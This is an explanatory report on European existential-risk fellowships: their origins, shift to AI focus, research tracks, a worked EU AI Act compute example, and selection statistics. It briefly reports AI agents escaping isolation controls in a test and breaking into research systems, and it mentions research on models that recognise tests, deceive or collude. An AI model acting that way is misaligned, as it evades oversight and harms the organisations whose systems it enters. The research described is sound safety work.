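# Summer research programmes at existential-risk centres in Europe

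## What the programmes are and how they began

A research fellowship on existential risk is a paid, full-time placement of about two to three months in which someone new to the field carries out one supervised project on a danger that could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Three small non-profits run the main ones in Europe: ERA in Cambridge, and Pivotal Research and LASR Labs in London. All three grew out of groups that students and community organisers started in 2021 and 2022. People still call them "summer research programmes" because the early rounds fell in the university holidays, though all three now run winter rounds too. Early fellows in Cambridge worked on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as artificial intelligence (AI), but fellows there now work almost entirely on AI.

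"Existential risk", or x-risk, covers only the most extreme disasters. In advertising its 2022 round, the Cambridge group that later became ERA listed the outcomes that a very successful project would make slightly less likely: human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of humanity's future potential (CERI, 2022). The last includes futures in which people survive but can never recover most of what they might have achieved, for example under a permanent worldwide tyranny. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not qualify, though it would count as a "global catastrophic risk", a wider term that the Swiss programme tended to use. Nandini Shiralkar, who founded the Cambridge programme, defended the narrow focus in Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme*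 (2023), arguing that people who think about global risks seldom consider the most extreme ones, and that even a small chance of losing everyone is reason enough for somebody to work on it.

Two kinds of research on AI come up throughout this report. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on measuring whether they do. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, it includes evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities, among other things), interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and control (keeping a system within bounds even if its aims differ from its operators'). AI governance is research on the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how AI is built and used. A governance fellow might ask how a regulator should word a rule, or what a company should do before it releases a new model. Technical AI governance lies between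 the two and covers technical work, such as auditing or measuring computing power, that lets people check whether rules are followed and enforce them.

### Who attends and what they do

The fellows' backgrounds vary. LASR Labs has taken undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. ERA's only formal requirement is a minimum age of 18, but its idea of the typical fellow seems to have shifted. In 2022 the organisers expected students and people early in their careers to benefit most, and they particularly encouraged undergraduates. ERA's invitation for winter 2027 is addressed to researchers "at any career stage" and to professionals from law, policy and security.

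Fellows spend most of the working day at a desk in a shared office. Each works on an individual project, except at LASR Labs, where fellows work in teams of three or four. A mentor, called a "supervisor" at LASR Labs, advises on the substance of the research. Mentors are experienced researchers, usually employed elsewhere. A research manager from the programme's own staff helps with scope, obstacles, deadlines and career plans. Pivotal Research (2026) promises every fellow a weekly one-to-one with the mentor and weekly help from a research manager. Talks, workshops and shared meals fill some of the remaining time. ERA (2023) reported in July that it had already held more than 20 events in that summer's round. The research schedule called for an abstract by the end of week 1, a presentation in week 5, and a symposium and the finished piece in week 8.

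The programmes are only loosely residential. Fellows in a cohort reliably share an office, but housing arrangements vary. CERI housed its 2022 fellows free of charge in a Cambridge college, while LASR Labs now gives its fellows a stipend for living in London and Pivotal helps with the cost of accommodation.

Most participants leave with a piece of writing. According to Pivotal Research's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (2025), most of its fellows complete a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, and policy briefs and blog posts are also common. Participants also leave with contacts and a better idea of whether research suits them. Some stay on for an extension, a further period of funding and supervision.

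The organisers disagree about which of these matters most. Aldred (2022), introducing the talks from CERI's closing symposium, wrote that the programme aimed more to train people for later careers than to have a direct effect through a summer's research. Shiralkar told her college much the same a year later. LASR Labs says it is built for research output, and every team there works towards an academic paper. A fellow who wrote a weak paper but went on to do good work would be a success by CERI's standard and somewhat disappointing by LASR's. Publication counts are therefore a better measure of LASR's success than of CERI's.

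### Origins in Cambridge, Switzerland and Oxford

Shiralkar was a student at Trinity College when she started the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) during the pandemic. The organisers were not satisfied with the first summer round, held in 2021. Before the next one, Shiralkar wrote in an online comment that they had developed "a completely different model", while CERI's team doubled from six people to twelve. The new version ran for ten weeks from July to September 2022, with room for 20 to 30 fellows.

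By the summer of 2023 the programme was called the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). Its staff have described this as simply a new name for CERI. More exactly, ERA was formerly CERI's research-fellowship side, according to the reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good). In 2023, 31 fellows came to Cambridge for eight weeks. ERA put its total number of fellows since 2021 at more than 60, so the 2023 cohort was about as large as the previous two combined.

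The Swiss programme began in the same year. The EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* describes the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. *May 2021* (2021), a list of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of the same movement, includes one to Naomi Nederlof for the first round, a six-week summer programme on global catastrophic risks for Swiss undergraduates and graduate students.

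It is hard to establish where those students met in 2021, because the grant entry doesn't mention a city. The 2022 round lasted eight weeks and was largely remote. CHERI brought the fellows together for the opening week in July and a closing weekend in August, with a couple of optional co-working gatherings in between. There is also little evidence of a special link with Zurich. CHERI's parent was a national organisation, and the first round was planned for students at any Swiss university and Swiss students abroad. It apparently opened to applicants from elsewhere in Europe when demand proved higher than expected, and a further grant paid for four extra students referred by other summer programmes. The 2023 round was clearly based in Geneva, where CHERI (2023) offered eight weeks in person from 3 July to 27 August and hoped above all for fellows interested in governance, because of its connections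 with policy organisations.

Zurich appears to have no residential programme of this kind in 2026 either, but there are much less demanding ways to learn about the subject there. *Existential risks and emerging risks*, for example, was a single discussion session at ETH Zurich, the federal technical university, with at most 45 minutes of suggested reading beforehand.

The fellowship ran in Geneva for one summer. In 2024 CHERI became Pivotal Research, a name that no longer tied it to one country, and moved the fellowship to London for nine weeks from 1 July. London offered more events and easier access to mentors. But a reader commenting on the announcement by Pivotal Research (2024) asked about the drawback of moving close to ERA and to MATS, a large AI safety fellowship based in Berkeley, California, that also has a London site, when far fewer people were doing this work on the European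 mainland.

The organisers largely agreed with that list of pros and cons. They decided to move because few people in Switzerland worked on catastrophic risks. Experience outside the established centres had also persuaded them that a fellowship cannot build such a community by itself, since most fellows leave after a season. Access to mentors hardly affected the decision, because they expected most of those meetings to happen by video anyway. Both their argument and the reader's worry were reasonable, and the move took the only mainland fellowship of the three out of Switzerland. It also brought the programmes closer through their staff, because one of Pivotal's two new directors, Tilman Räuker, had been a research manager at ERA.

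LASR Labs has its roots in Oxford, where the founders of a new student group for technical AI safety began running talks, reading courses and supervised research projects called "Labs" in January 2022. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, the founders' account, explains that each project took only about an hour a week of an expert's time, which was an advantage if a shortage of mentors was holding the field back. The format survived, though the founders later said they no longer endorsed everything in the account.

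By the summer of 2023, AI Safety Hub was running Labs, a twelve-week programme, part-time or full-time, for groups of three to five. It had no money to pay participants that year (AI Safety Hub, 2023), but the five groups produced five papers, including one on how language models learn to deceive and one on how to stop AI agents from colluding. In 2024 the programme became London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs and asked for full-time, in-person attendance from 1 July to 20 September, in teams of four (LASR Labs, 2024). The teams worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a charity whose shared office also houses research groups such as Apollo Research. Pivotal held its first London round in the same building that summer.

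### From several dangers to one

ERA and Pivotal had to narrow their subject, but LASR Labs did not, because its predecessors worked only on AI. In 2023 ERA still sorted its fellows into AI safety, biosecurity, climate, nuclear weapons and a mixed category, each with its own research manager. Topics that summer included climate tipping points and catastrophic biological risk worldwide, and one fellow was writing a doctorate on American nuclear strategy.

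Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the American foundation that had funded the earlier rounds, later made a grant for a Cambridge fellowship that "focuses on reducing risks from advanced AI", as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship*. It is not clear from the grant whether the funder wanted this narrower focus or agreed to ERA's plan. The programme now calls itself the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, and all three of its tracks concern AI.

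Pivotal followed a similar course about a year later, judging by the calls for applications. Of the 15 fellows in its 2024 cohort, seven worked on AI governance, six on technical AI safety and two on biosecurity (Pivotal Research, 2024). That source, the call for the following winter, still listed biosecurity as a separate subject. A few months later, Pivotal Research's *Applications open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship* (2025) included biology only as "AI-Bio", now more often written AIxBio, which is work on how AI changes biological risks and the defences against them.

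In its call for winter 2027, ERA (2026) gives its current reasons for specialising in AI safety. It argues that the next two to three years could be critical and that few people are trained to work across technical and policy questions. It also cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got around the isolation controls in an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. These are good reasons to train more people in AI safety, but they do not imply that nuclear war or engineered pandemics have become less dangerous, and ERA does not claim this. Its case for specialising is based on urgency and on a judgement about where another 30 people would make the most difference.

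Biology has partly returned as a topic. For the summer of 2026, ERA (2026) announced an additional fellowship on AIxBio, and Pivotal started a separate Frontier Biodefense Fellowship in London for at least 20 fellows, from 3 August to 2 October. Pivotal Research (2026) uses "biodefence" to mean chiefly the systems that protect people once prevention has failed, such as early detection and protective equipment. Much of that has little to do with computers, but Pivotal's argument for starting now still involves AI, because it expects biological risks to rise for a time as AI systems become more capable. Nuclear war and climate change have not made a similar return at either organisation.

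### From one summer to most of the year

CHERI and its successor, Pivotal, held one round each summer from 2021 to 2024. Pivotal then held four rounds in the next two years, not counting the biodefence programme. Pivotal's first winter round ran from 3 February to 4 April 2025. LASR Labs also moved to two cohorts in 2025, with one in spring and another that LASR Labs (2025) announced for 28 July to 24 October. ERA added a winter round in 2026. *Fellowship (Winter 2026)* (2025), a notice on a careers board, gives its dates as 2 February to 27 March, and a ten-week summer round followed.

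In 2026, Pivotal's summer round at LISA began on 29 June. The LASR Labs round, which LASR Labs (2026) scheduled for 20 July to 16 October, started before Pivotal's had finished, and the biodefence fellows arrived in August. At least one programme was therefore in session from the end of June to the middle of October, and fellows on extensions stayed longer. This partly addresses the weakness that Pivotal's organisers had seen in Switzerland, where everybody left at the end of the season.

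Winter rounds probably also change who can attend. A programme that runs from January to late March or April overlaps with the teaching term at most universities, so an undergraduate would have to take leave. Attending is easier for someone between jobs or a doctoral student with a flexible supervisor. This fits the change in ERA's wording about whom it wants, though ERA does not make the connection.

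### Programmes, university centres and research institutes

The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) provided mentors for the fellowship but did not run it. CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) describes the projects that its researchers and affiliates mentored that summer. Lalitha Sundaram worked with two fellows, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney, on whether companies that make DNA to order can reliably screen out dangerous sequences. Haydn Belfield guided a study of how flaws in machine learning could raise the risk of nuclear war if armed forces built it into their early-warning systems, and Cecil Abungu guided one on state surveillance. By the following summer, Pálya was ERA's community manager and a research manager for some of the biosecurity fellows.

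ERA was also legally based outside the university. In 2023 it operated as a project of Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit that acted as its fiscal sponsor and handled much of its administration. Other parts of the university help with publicity. Trinity College wrote about the 2023 round, and C2D3's *ERA* (2026), a notice from Cambridge's centre for data-driven discovery, advertised the summer 2026 round. ERA awards the places, though a fellow in Cambridge may well have a mentor from the university. ERA also draws mentors from AI companies, think tanks and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

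Two research institutes in London run outwardly similar fellowships. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), once part of the University of Oxford and now independent, runs three-month fellowships in summer and winter. In GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, each fellow pursues a topic of their choice under a supervisor from GovAI's staff or network. The parallel *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* covers projects other than traditional research, proposed by GovAI or a partner organisation.

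The Center on Long-Term Risk studies "s-risks", or risks of suffering on a vast scale in the far future. It has held one fellowship round a year, each summer, since 2020, so the fellowship is older than any of the three main programmes. In its eight-week *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026), fellows joined the centre's own team, and those on the empirical stream could bring a project, choose one from a list or work on one already under way.

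Research institutes run these programmes partly to recruit staff. Most of the researchers the Center on Long-Term Risk hired over the past four years had first been fellows, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship*. ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs have few research posts of their own, so most of their fellows have to find work elsewhere.

The table gives a recent round of each of the five programmes. Not all of them publish cohort sizes. ERA had 31 fellows in 2023, which is a rough guide to its size. LASR Labs produced five papers in 2024, each from a team of four, which implies about 20 people.

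| Programme | Round | City | Weeks | Cohort size | Individual or team work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | Winter 2027 (18 January – 26 March) | Cambridge | 10 | Not stated (31 in 2023) | Individual |
| Pivotal Research | Summer 2026 (29 June – 28 August) | London | 9 | About 25 | Individual |
| LASR Labs | Winter 2027 (11 January – 9 April) | London | 13 | Not stated (about 20 in 2024) | Teams of 3–4 |
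| GovAI, research track | Winter 2027 (18 January – 9 April) | London | 12 | Not stated | Individual |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Summer 2026 (from 29 June) | London | 8 | Not stated | Individual, or on a staff researcher's project |

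## How technical and governance research are combined

LASR Labs has the narrowest remit of the three main programmes, because every team there does technical work and none studies governance topics such as export controls or company law. Its projects have covered control, evaluation and alignment, and it wants each one to focus on a concrete "threat model", a specific account of how an AI system could cause a disaster. Some teams use black-box methods, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, and others use white-box methods, which examine the calculations inside. Fellows see some variety in the opening week, when they compare several projects.

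ERA divides its fellows among three tracks: technical AI safety, AI governance and technical AI governance. Pivotal covers the same three subjects and AIxBio in a single cohort. Mentors for its seventh cohort included Stefan Heimersheim, on the internal workings of models, and Max Reddel, on what middle powers should do about advanced AI. At either programme, technical and governance fellows may share an office.

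### A worked question: how much computing power did a company use?

Technical AI governance is the least familiar of these subjects. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a catalogue of research questions, explains that such work can show where intervention is needed, test whether a proposed measure would work, or provide ways to enforce a rule. For example, enforcing a rule may require checking how much computing power, or "compute", a company used to train a model.

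In the European Union, some legal duties depend on how much compute was used to train a model. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk". The company must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching that figure and keep records of how it estimated the compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

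An engineer can make the estimate in two ways. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes them as tracking the use of the chips and calculating the operations from the model's architecture, with a permitted error of 30% in either case. Suppose that a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections:

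6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The same company used 10,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40% of that speed on average:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million = 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company's compute is just below the threshold when calculated from the architecture and just above it when calculated from the chips. Both figures could be accurate, because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore separates "model FLOP", which exclude the repeated calculations, from "hardware FLOP", which include them. The gap can be much wider. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed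 1.5 × 10²⁵.

An engineer can explain the discrepancy, but deciding which number the law means is largely a lawyer's job. The lawyer has to decide whether to count repeated operations, failed runs, or a smaller model that the company trained only to produce data for the large one. The European Commission (2025) treats what to estimate and how to estimate it as separate topics in an annex to its guidelines. The lawyer also has to work out what follows from exceeding the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a company above the threshold can still contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk.

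All of this relies on the company's own figures, which a regulator could check through "compute accounting". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as a developer proving what every job in its data centres was, without revealing the private details, and showing that the jobs add up to the centres' full capacity. If the chips could have performed 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a given period and the company accounts for 2.4 × 10²⁵, the remaining 0.6 × 10²⁵ is too small to include a hidden run above the threshold.

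Repeated calculations cause trouble here too. If the company declared only its model FLOP, the total might be 1.6 × 10²⁵. That would leave 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained, enough for a secret run, even if the company had done nothing wrong. A dishonest company could also blame repeated calculations for operations it had used for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives one option, which is to cap the number of hardware operations a company may claim for each model operation.

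Electricity is easier to measure but less informative. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), or a steady 150 kilowatts. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or financial modelling. Software that also analyses network traffic and memory use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. At that rate it would still misjudge about 50 jobs in every thousand, and it might do worse against an operator trying to disguise the work.

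A regulator also needs a legal right to see such readings. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The European Commission still prefers to start with technical discussions with companies. Requests for documents fall far short of accounting for every job in a data centre, which would require both new instruments and new law.

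### ERA's projects in the summer of 2026

ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people and their projects: seven in technical AI safety, eight in technical governance and nine in AI governance.

Nicholas Grabar, in the technical safety track, studied "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested. He looked for signs of it in the model's internal states, because a model may recognise a test without its output showing this. Evaluation awareness also matters to regulators, since a model that behaves well only during safety tests could pass them and still be dangerous in use.

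Joshua Obayomi, an undergraduate at the University of Warwick, worked in the technical governance track. He asked whether reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, makes it cheaper to spread training across several sites. If it does, an inspector who watches only the largest data centres could miss a large training run, and compute accounting would have to cover many more buildings. In the governance track, Darryl Slabe studied when a company should face criminal liability for developing or deploying dangerous AI. He had previously worked in corporate law, criminal prosecution and law reform.

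The tracks are not strictly separated, however. Judging by their titles, only three of the eight technical governance projects, including Obayomi's, are mainly about checking how somebody has trained or run a model. Three others concern how models behave, such as how well they keep secrets, and would fit just as well under technical safety. The remaining two are Mia Baker's recommendations on British labour policy and a legal project by Prakriti Bandhan, an Indian-qualified lawyer, on how much systemic risk companies may accept under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bandhan's biography even describes her as an AI governance fellow.

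ERA's tracks overlapped in a similar way in 2025. *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists Adam Dionne, a doctoral student in applied physics at Harvard, under technical safety, though his project was on safety frameworks for future AI companies. It is unclear whether such fellows changed direction after arriving or whether ERA grouped them by background. Either way, the tracks seem to be loose labels, so ERA's programme is more like Pivotal's single cohort than the formal division suggests.

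### Two specialised fellowships

GovAI's seasonal fellowship covers only AI governance, but it has separate tracks for people who do and don't want research careers. On the research track, fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field and then settle on a proposal with their supervisor, whom they meet weekly. The result may be a report, a journal article, an opinion piece or a blog post, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Research managers help fellows choose the most useful format, and fellows comment on each other's drafts at work-in-progress meetings. There are also seminars and question sessions with outside experts.

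In its call for the *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, GovAI invited fellows to choose their own projects, with two weeks to decide and ten to carry them out. For winter 2027, GovAI or a partner organisation proposes the projects instead. This change apparently came after GovAI had published the summer call, since partners, including UK AISI, had already submitted projects for summer 2026. Past fellows have organised events, designed training for policymakers, written policy memos and built software for an organisation's internal use.

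In its latest call, GovAI directs people who want to do policy research, or explain research to policymakers, to the research track rather than the applied track, because its researchers do their own policy engagement. The applied track is mostly for future managers, communications staff and organisers. GovAI considers them some of the most sought-after people in the field, but gives no figures on vacancies.

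Both tracks pay £12,000 and have the same selection process. Applicants who pass the written application stage take a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning, followed by a paid work test, an interview and reference checks. GovAI recruits from many disciplines, including computer science, economics, cybersecurity and China studies, so its fellows may bring very different training to their shared subject.

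The Center on Long-Term Risk specialises in one goal, preventing suffering on a vast scale, which its fellows have pursued by very different methods. Projects that began during the fellowship include a model of how alien civilisations might spread through space, case studies of how people have governed risky technologies themselves, and a paper on AI systems that disagree about what is fair (Center on Long-Term Risk).

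In 2026 the centre wanted more experimental work, particularly on "model personas", the characters that a language model can adopt. Researchers there want to know when a persona becomes spiteful, sadistic or punitive, because a capable system with such traits might have a motive to cause suffering. Daniel Tan used his fellowship to develop the work that became "inoculation prompting". In this technique, developers ask a model to show a bad trait during training so that it is less likely to show the trait later without being asked. He later joined the centre as a researcher.

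Another priority was "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the way AI systems bargain that make a breakdown less harmful without altering either side's bargaining position. For example, two systems might agree in advance to settle a failed negotiation by simulating a conflict and accepting the result. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a real fight, but nobody would suffer the damage. The centre expected to take at most one fellow on its broadest topic, which interventions in AI development reliably reduce these risks and which might backfire.

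The Center on Long-Term Risk mainly wanted people who were seriously considering a move into this research, although earlier fellows had included school students and people with doctorates. It paid fellows £4,925 a month. Applicants filled in a short form, answered longer written questions, took a paid research test (£350 for about eight hours) and had an interview. The programme is flexible once fellows arrive, and some past fellows began their main project more than a month in, which leaves less than half of an eight-week schedule for the project.

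### Biology returns in 2026

The two new biosecurity fellowships differ in how they separate biosecurity from AI. ERA launched its AIxBiosecurity fellowship with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, which works to bring people into the field. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes an eight-week programme devoted to AIxBio and open to people from policy, public health, the life sciences and machine learning. By the summer, the programme had grown to ten weeks, beginning on 6 July 2026. EBRC, an American engineering-biology consortium, lists graduate students as the target group in its notice *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub*, whereas ERA invites anyone over 18.

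At Pivotal's Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, AIxBio is only one of eight subjects. The others include detection, protective equipment, medical countermeasures and "biohardening" (making buildings safer against airborne disease). Another is mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. The reasoning behind this emphasis is that engineered pathogens could take countless forms but can enter the body by only a few routes, so a good respirator may help against a disease that nobody predicted.

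Pivotal's biodefence fellowship does not require a background in biology. It is open to organisers and builders as well as researchers, because Pivotal thinks much of the necessary work will not be research. Pivotal often encourages fellows to work in groups. Strong projects can be extended by up to two months, compared with six in its AI fellowship. Pivotal expects the AI fellowship's format to transfer well, and believes biodefence is so short of people that even one cohort could make a large difference. These are predictions, and the first cohort finished only in October 2026.

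*A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* favours separate biology programmes over biology tracks in larger ones because they would build stronger networks and more expertise within the organisation. It treats adding a track as an easier alternative. ERA's version falls between the two. The Cambridge Biosecurity Hub runs it, according to a comment on the call, while EBRC mentions research support from ERA.

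### Mixing or specialising

The main argument for a mixed cohort is that people in different fields can help each other. ERA's 2026 list is some evidence that they had the chance to. Ari Deller, a philosopher, was trying to define "harmful manipulation" by AI, Miguel Guerrero was studying manipulation in elections, and Paulina Tomaszewska, in the technical track, was studying persuasion among groups of language models. Three other fellows worked on incidents: Cath Ge-Wang was designing tests based on recent losses of control, Bella Willhite was asking who should know when AI agents fail, and Anastasia Gnatenko was working out how British public services should report AI incidents. A purely technical programme would have had only one person working on each topic.

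It is unclear from the list whether these people ever discussed their projects or whether any paper improved as a result, and none of the programmes appears to have measured this. The case for contact across fields therefore still rests on the organisers' reasoning. That reasoning is plausible, especially for a question like the compute threshold, where an engineer and a lawyer each know part of the answer. It is harder to see what a project on the internal workings of a model would gain from such contact.

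Specialised programmes can also provide some contact between technical and governance researchers through where they are based. At LISA, LASR Labs' teams work near Pivotal's fellows and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a governance think tank. People also combine the fields by attending one programme after another. Jazon Szabo completed fellowships at LASR Labs and MATS before going to ERA to work on the legitimacy of AI alignment and the threat of authoritarianism.

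There is better evidence that fellows can change direction, but it does not favour mixed programmes. Oscar Delaney, who studied DNA screening at CERI in 2022, was later a Pivotal mentor on geopolitics and superintelligence. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* reports that some fellows tried subjects entirely new to them, though the programme covers only governance. Former fellows of LASR Labs, a purely technical programme, have gone to work at the EU's AI Act office. These individual cases do not show how often fellows change fields or whether they would have done so anyway.

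The argument against mixing technical and governance researchers is that they need different training. In a cohort with a philosopher, a prosecutor and a machine-learning engineer, a workshop on experimental design will be too basic for one fellow and irrelevant to another. LASR Labs, by contrast, can assume that everyone needs to run experiments on models. The argument is sensible, but nobody seems to have compared what fellows learn in mixed and specialised cohorts. ERA's 2023 feedback on methods training is a poor guide to the present mixture because that cohort still included nuclear and climate projects. Longer programmes might help in any case. Pivotal's next round offers 15 weeks of funded research from 18 January, according to tobias h's announcement on the discussion site LessWrong.

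Specialised programmes have a clearer advantage in how many peers work on the same problem. Every LASR Labs fellow has two or three teammates on the same paper. At ERA, Harper Gibbs was checking how AI systems store and move data while they run. Gibbs's closest colleagues were probably Obayomi and Deeksha Dangwal, whose projects used quite different techniques, so a mentor may well have been the best person to ask a detailed question about hardware.

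Pivotal suggests from its own experience that a good match with a particular mentor can often matter more than an applicant's overall background, but it publishes no data to support this. If Pivotal is right, the mix of fellows in a cohort may matter less than which mentor each fellow works for.

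## How fellows are selected and matched with mentors

Each programme must decide whom to admit and which mentor and research question each fellow should have. ERA makes these decisions one after the other, Pivotal makes them largely together, and LASR Labs leaves the choice of project until the fellows have arrived. The order affects who sets the research question and how a good applicant can end up with an unsuitable project or no place.

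### ERA's 2023 round

ERA's review of its own 2023 round is the fullest public account of how one of these programmes selects fellows. ERA accepted applications for 22 days and received 631 from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one subject. AI governance attracted 167 applications, technical AI safety 127 and nuclear weapons 51. More than half of all applications arrived within three days of the deadline. Most applicants had heard of the fellowship through personal connections or the effective altruism community. Fellows came from each of these sources in roughly the same proportions as applicants, so a community connection seems to have made people more likely to apply but did not obviously improve their chances of selection.

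Applicants sent a CV, which counted for very little, and answered open-ended questions. Everyone answered the same questions on motivation, reasoning and past experience, plus some specific to their subject. ERA then invited 80 applicants, or 13%, to an interview of about half an hour with the research manager for their subject. Each manager asked all their interviewees the same questions, partly to test their knowledge and partly to hear how they reasoned about something they had not prepared.

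Within each subject, ERA ranked candidates roughly by a weighted average of their scores, giving the written application a weight of five and the interview a weight of three because the application was much longer. If both were marked out of ten, a candidate one point behind another on the application would need to score about 1.7 points higher than them in the interview to catch up.

In practice the interview probably counted for more than three-eighths. Only people with high written scores reached that stage, so those scores must have been fairly close together, and a wide spread of interview marks would determine most of the final ranking. ERA found that the interviews changed its ranking considerably and saw this as a reason to keep them, since an interview that merely reproduced the written ranking would waste everyone's time.

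That reasoning is only half convincing, because interviews would reorder the list whether they picked up something real about the candidates or were mostly noise. To tell the difference, ERA would have to check whether interview scores predicted how well the fellows' research went, and its review does not include such a check. Some positive correlation between the two scores remained among the 80, which is mildly reassuring because a correlation usually shrinks when the weaker candidates have already gone.

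ERA had planned for about 20 fellows, three or four per subject, but it liked so many applicants that it took 31, and made room by letting some work remotely. Marks were not comparable across subjects, so the organisers used their judgement to decide how many places to give each subject. The final group had 16 men, 13 women and two people who were non-binary or did not specify. Ten came from the United States and nine from the United Kingdom, and no other country had more than two.

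ERA's organisers asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form, a limit they later called unrealistic and their own mistake. The 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, with answers ranging from one hour to 20. Nine of them thought the form slightly too long and eight thought it about right. However, they had all been accepted, so they had less reason to resent the time than the 525 applicants ERA turned down.

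Each ERA assessor read whole applications, so a candidate's score depended partly on how strict that assessor was, and a strong first answer could raise the mark for the second. ERA wanted each assessor to mark every candidate's answer to a single question, but its hiring software did not allow this. Assessors also lost time deciding how to penalise answers over the word limit. Several applicants turned out to be under 18, and ERA thought several others were overqualified. The rejection email contained so many helpful links that some spam filters caught it, leaving some applicants thinking ERA had never replied.

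ERA sent offers quickly, 16 days after the deadline, and gave feedback to 19 of the 23 people who asked for it. It also referred some candidates to other programmes, including the Swiss one.

ERA's organisers considered asking applicants what they would do that summer if ERA rejected them. Giving preference to people without a good alternative might have increased the programme's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. They left the question off the application form because it would reward applicants for making their other options look worse than they were.

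### Acceptance rates

The year before, three student-founded programmes ran similar fellowships at the same time, but their numbers were very different. The table compares them with ERA's 2023 round and Pivotal's most recent summer round. Rates are places divided by applications.

| Programme | Round | Applications | Places | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge (CERI, later ERA) | 2022 | About 650 | 24 | 3.7% |
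| Stanford (SERI) | 2022 | About 325 | 33 | 10% |
| Switzerland (CHERI, later Pivotal) | 2022 | About 80 | 21 | 26% |
| ERA | 2023 | 631 | 31 | 4.9% |
| Pivotal | Summer 2026 | Not stated | About 25 | About 3% (typical) |

Applicants to CHERI, the Swiss programme, were about seven times as likely to get a place as applicants to Cambridge, but that doesn't mean the Swiss fellows were weaker. CHERI drew on a smaller pool, and most of its applicants who were new to existential risk had found it through Swiss university newsletters. It also deliberately gave some places to people who knew little about the subject. Its founder, Naomi Nederlof, considered these places risky but thought they could do a lot of good, because people already committed to the field had a better chance of getting a similar place elsewhere. Cambridge advertised more widely, spent about £500 on social media, and had two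 people mark each application without knowing whose it was. Stanford could take 33 people partly because 21 of them worked remotely.

A programme's acceptance rate also depends on whether it counts applications or applicants. In 2023, ERA accepted 4.9% of applications, or 5.6% of applicants. A programme that shortens its application form will probably attract more casual applications and so look more selective without becoming harder to get into.

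Pivotal says it usually accepts about 3% of applicants, and that similar programmes accept 1–5%. At that rate, the roughly 25 places in its summer 2026 round would imply about 830 applications. Larkin's directory, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), cites a slightly higher May 2026 estimate of 3–10% for selective full-time programmes, and about 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship, based on more than 2,000 applications.

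The Cambridge and Pivotal figures don't clearly support the common assumption among applicants that competition is increasing every year. Cambridge was already accepting fewer than one in 25 applicants in 2022. Pivotal grew from 15 fellows in 2024 to 38 over the whole of 2025, which may have kept acceptance rates fairly steady as applications rose.

### Three ways to join a fellow, a mentor and a project

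#### ERA: admission first

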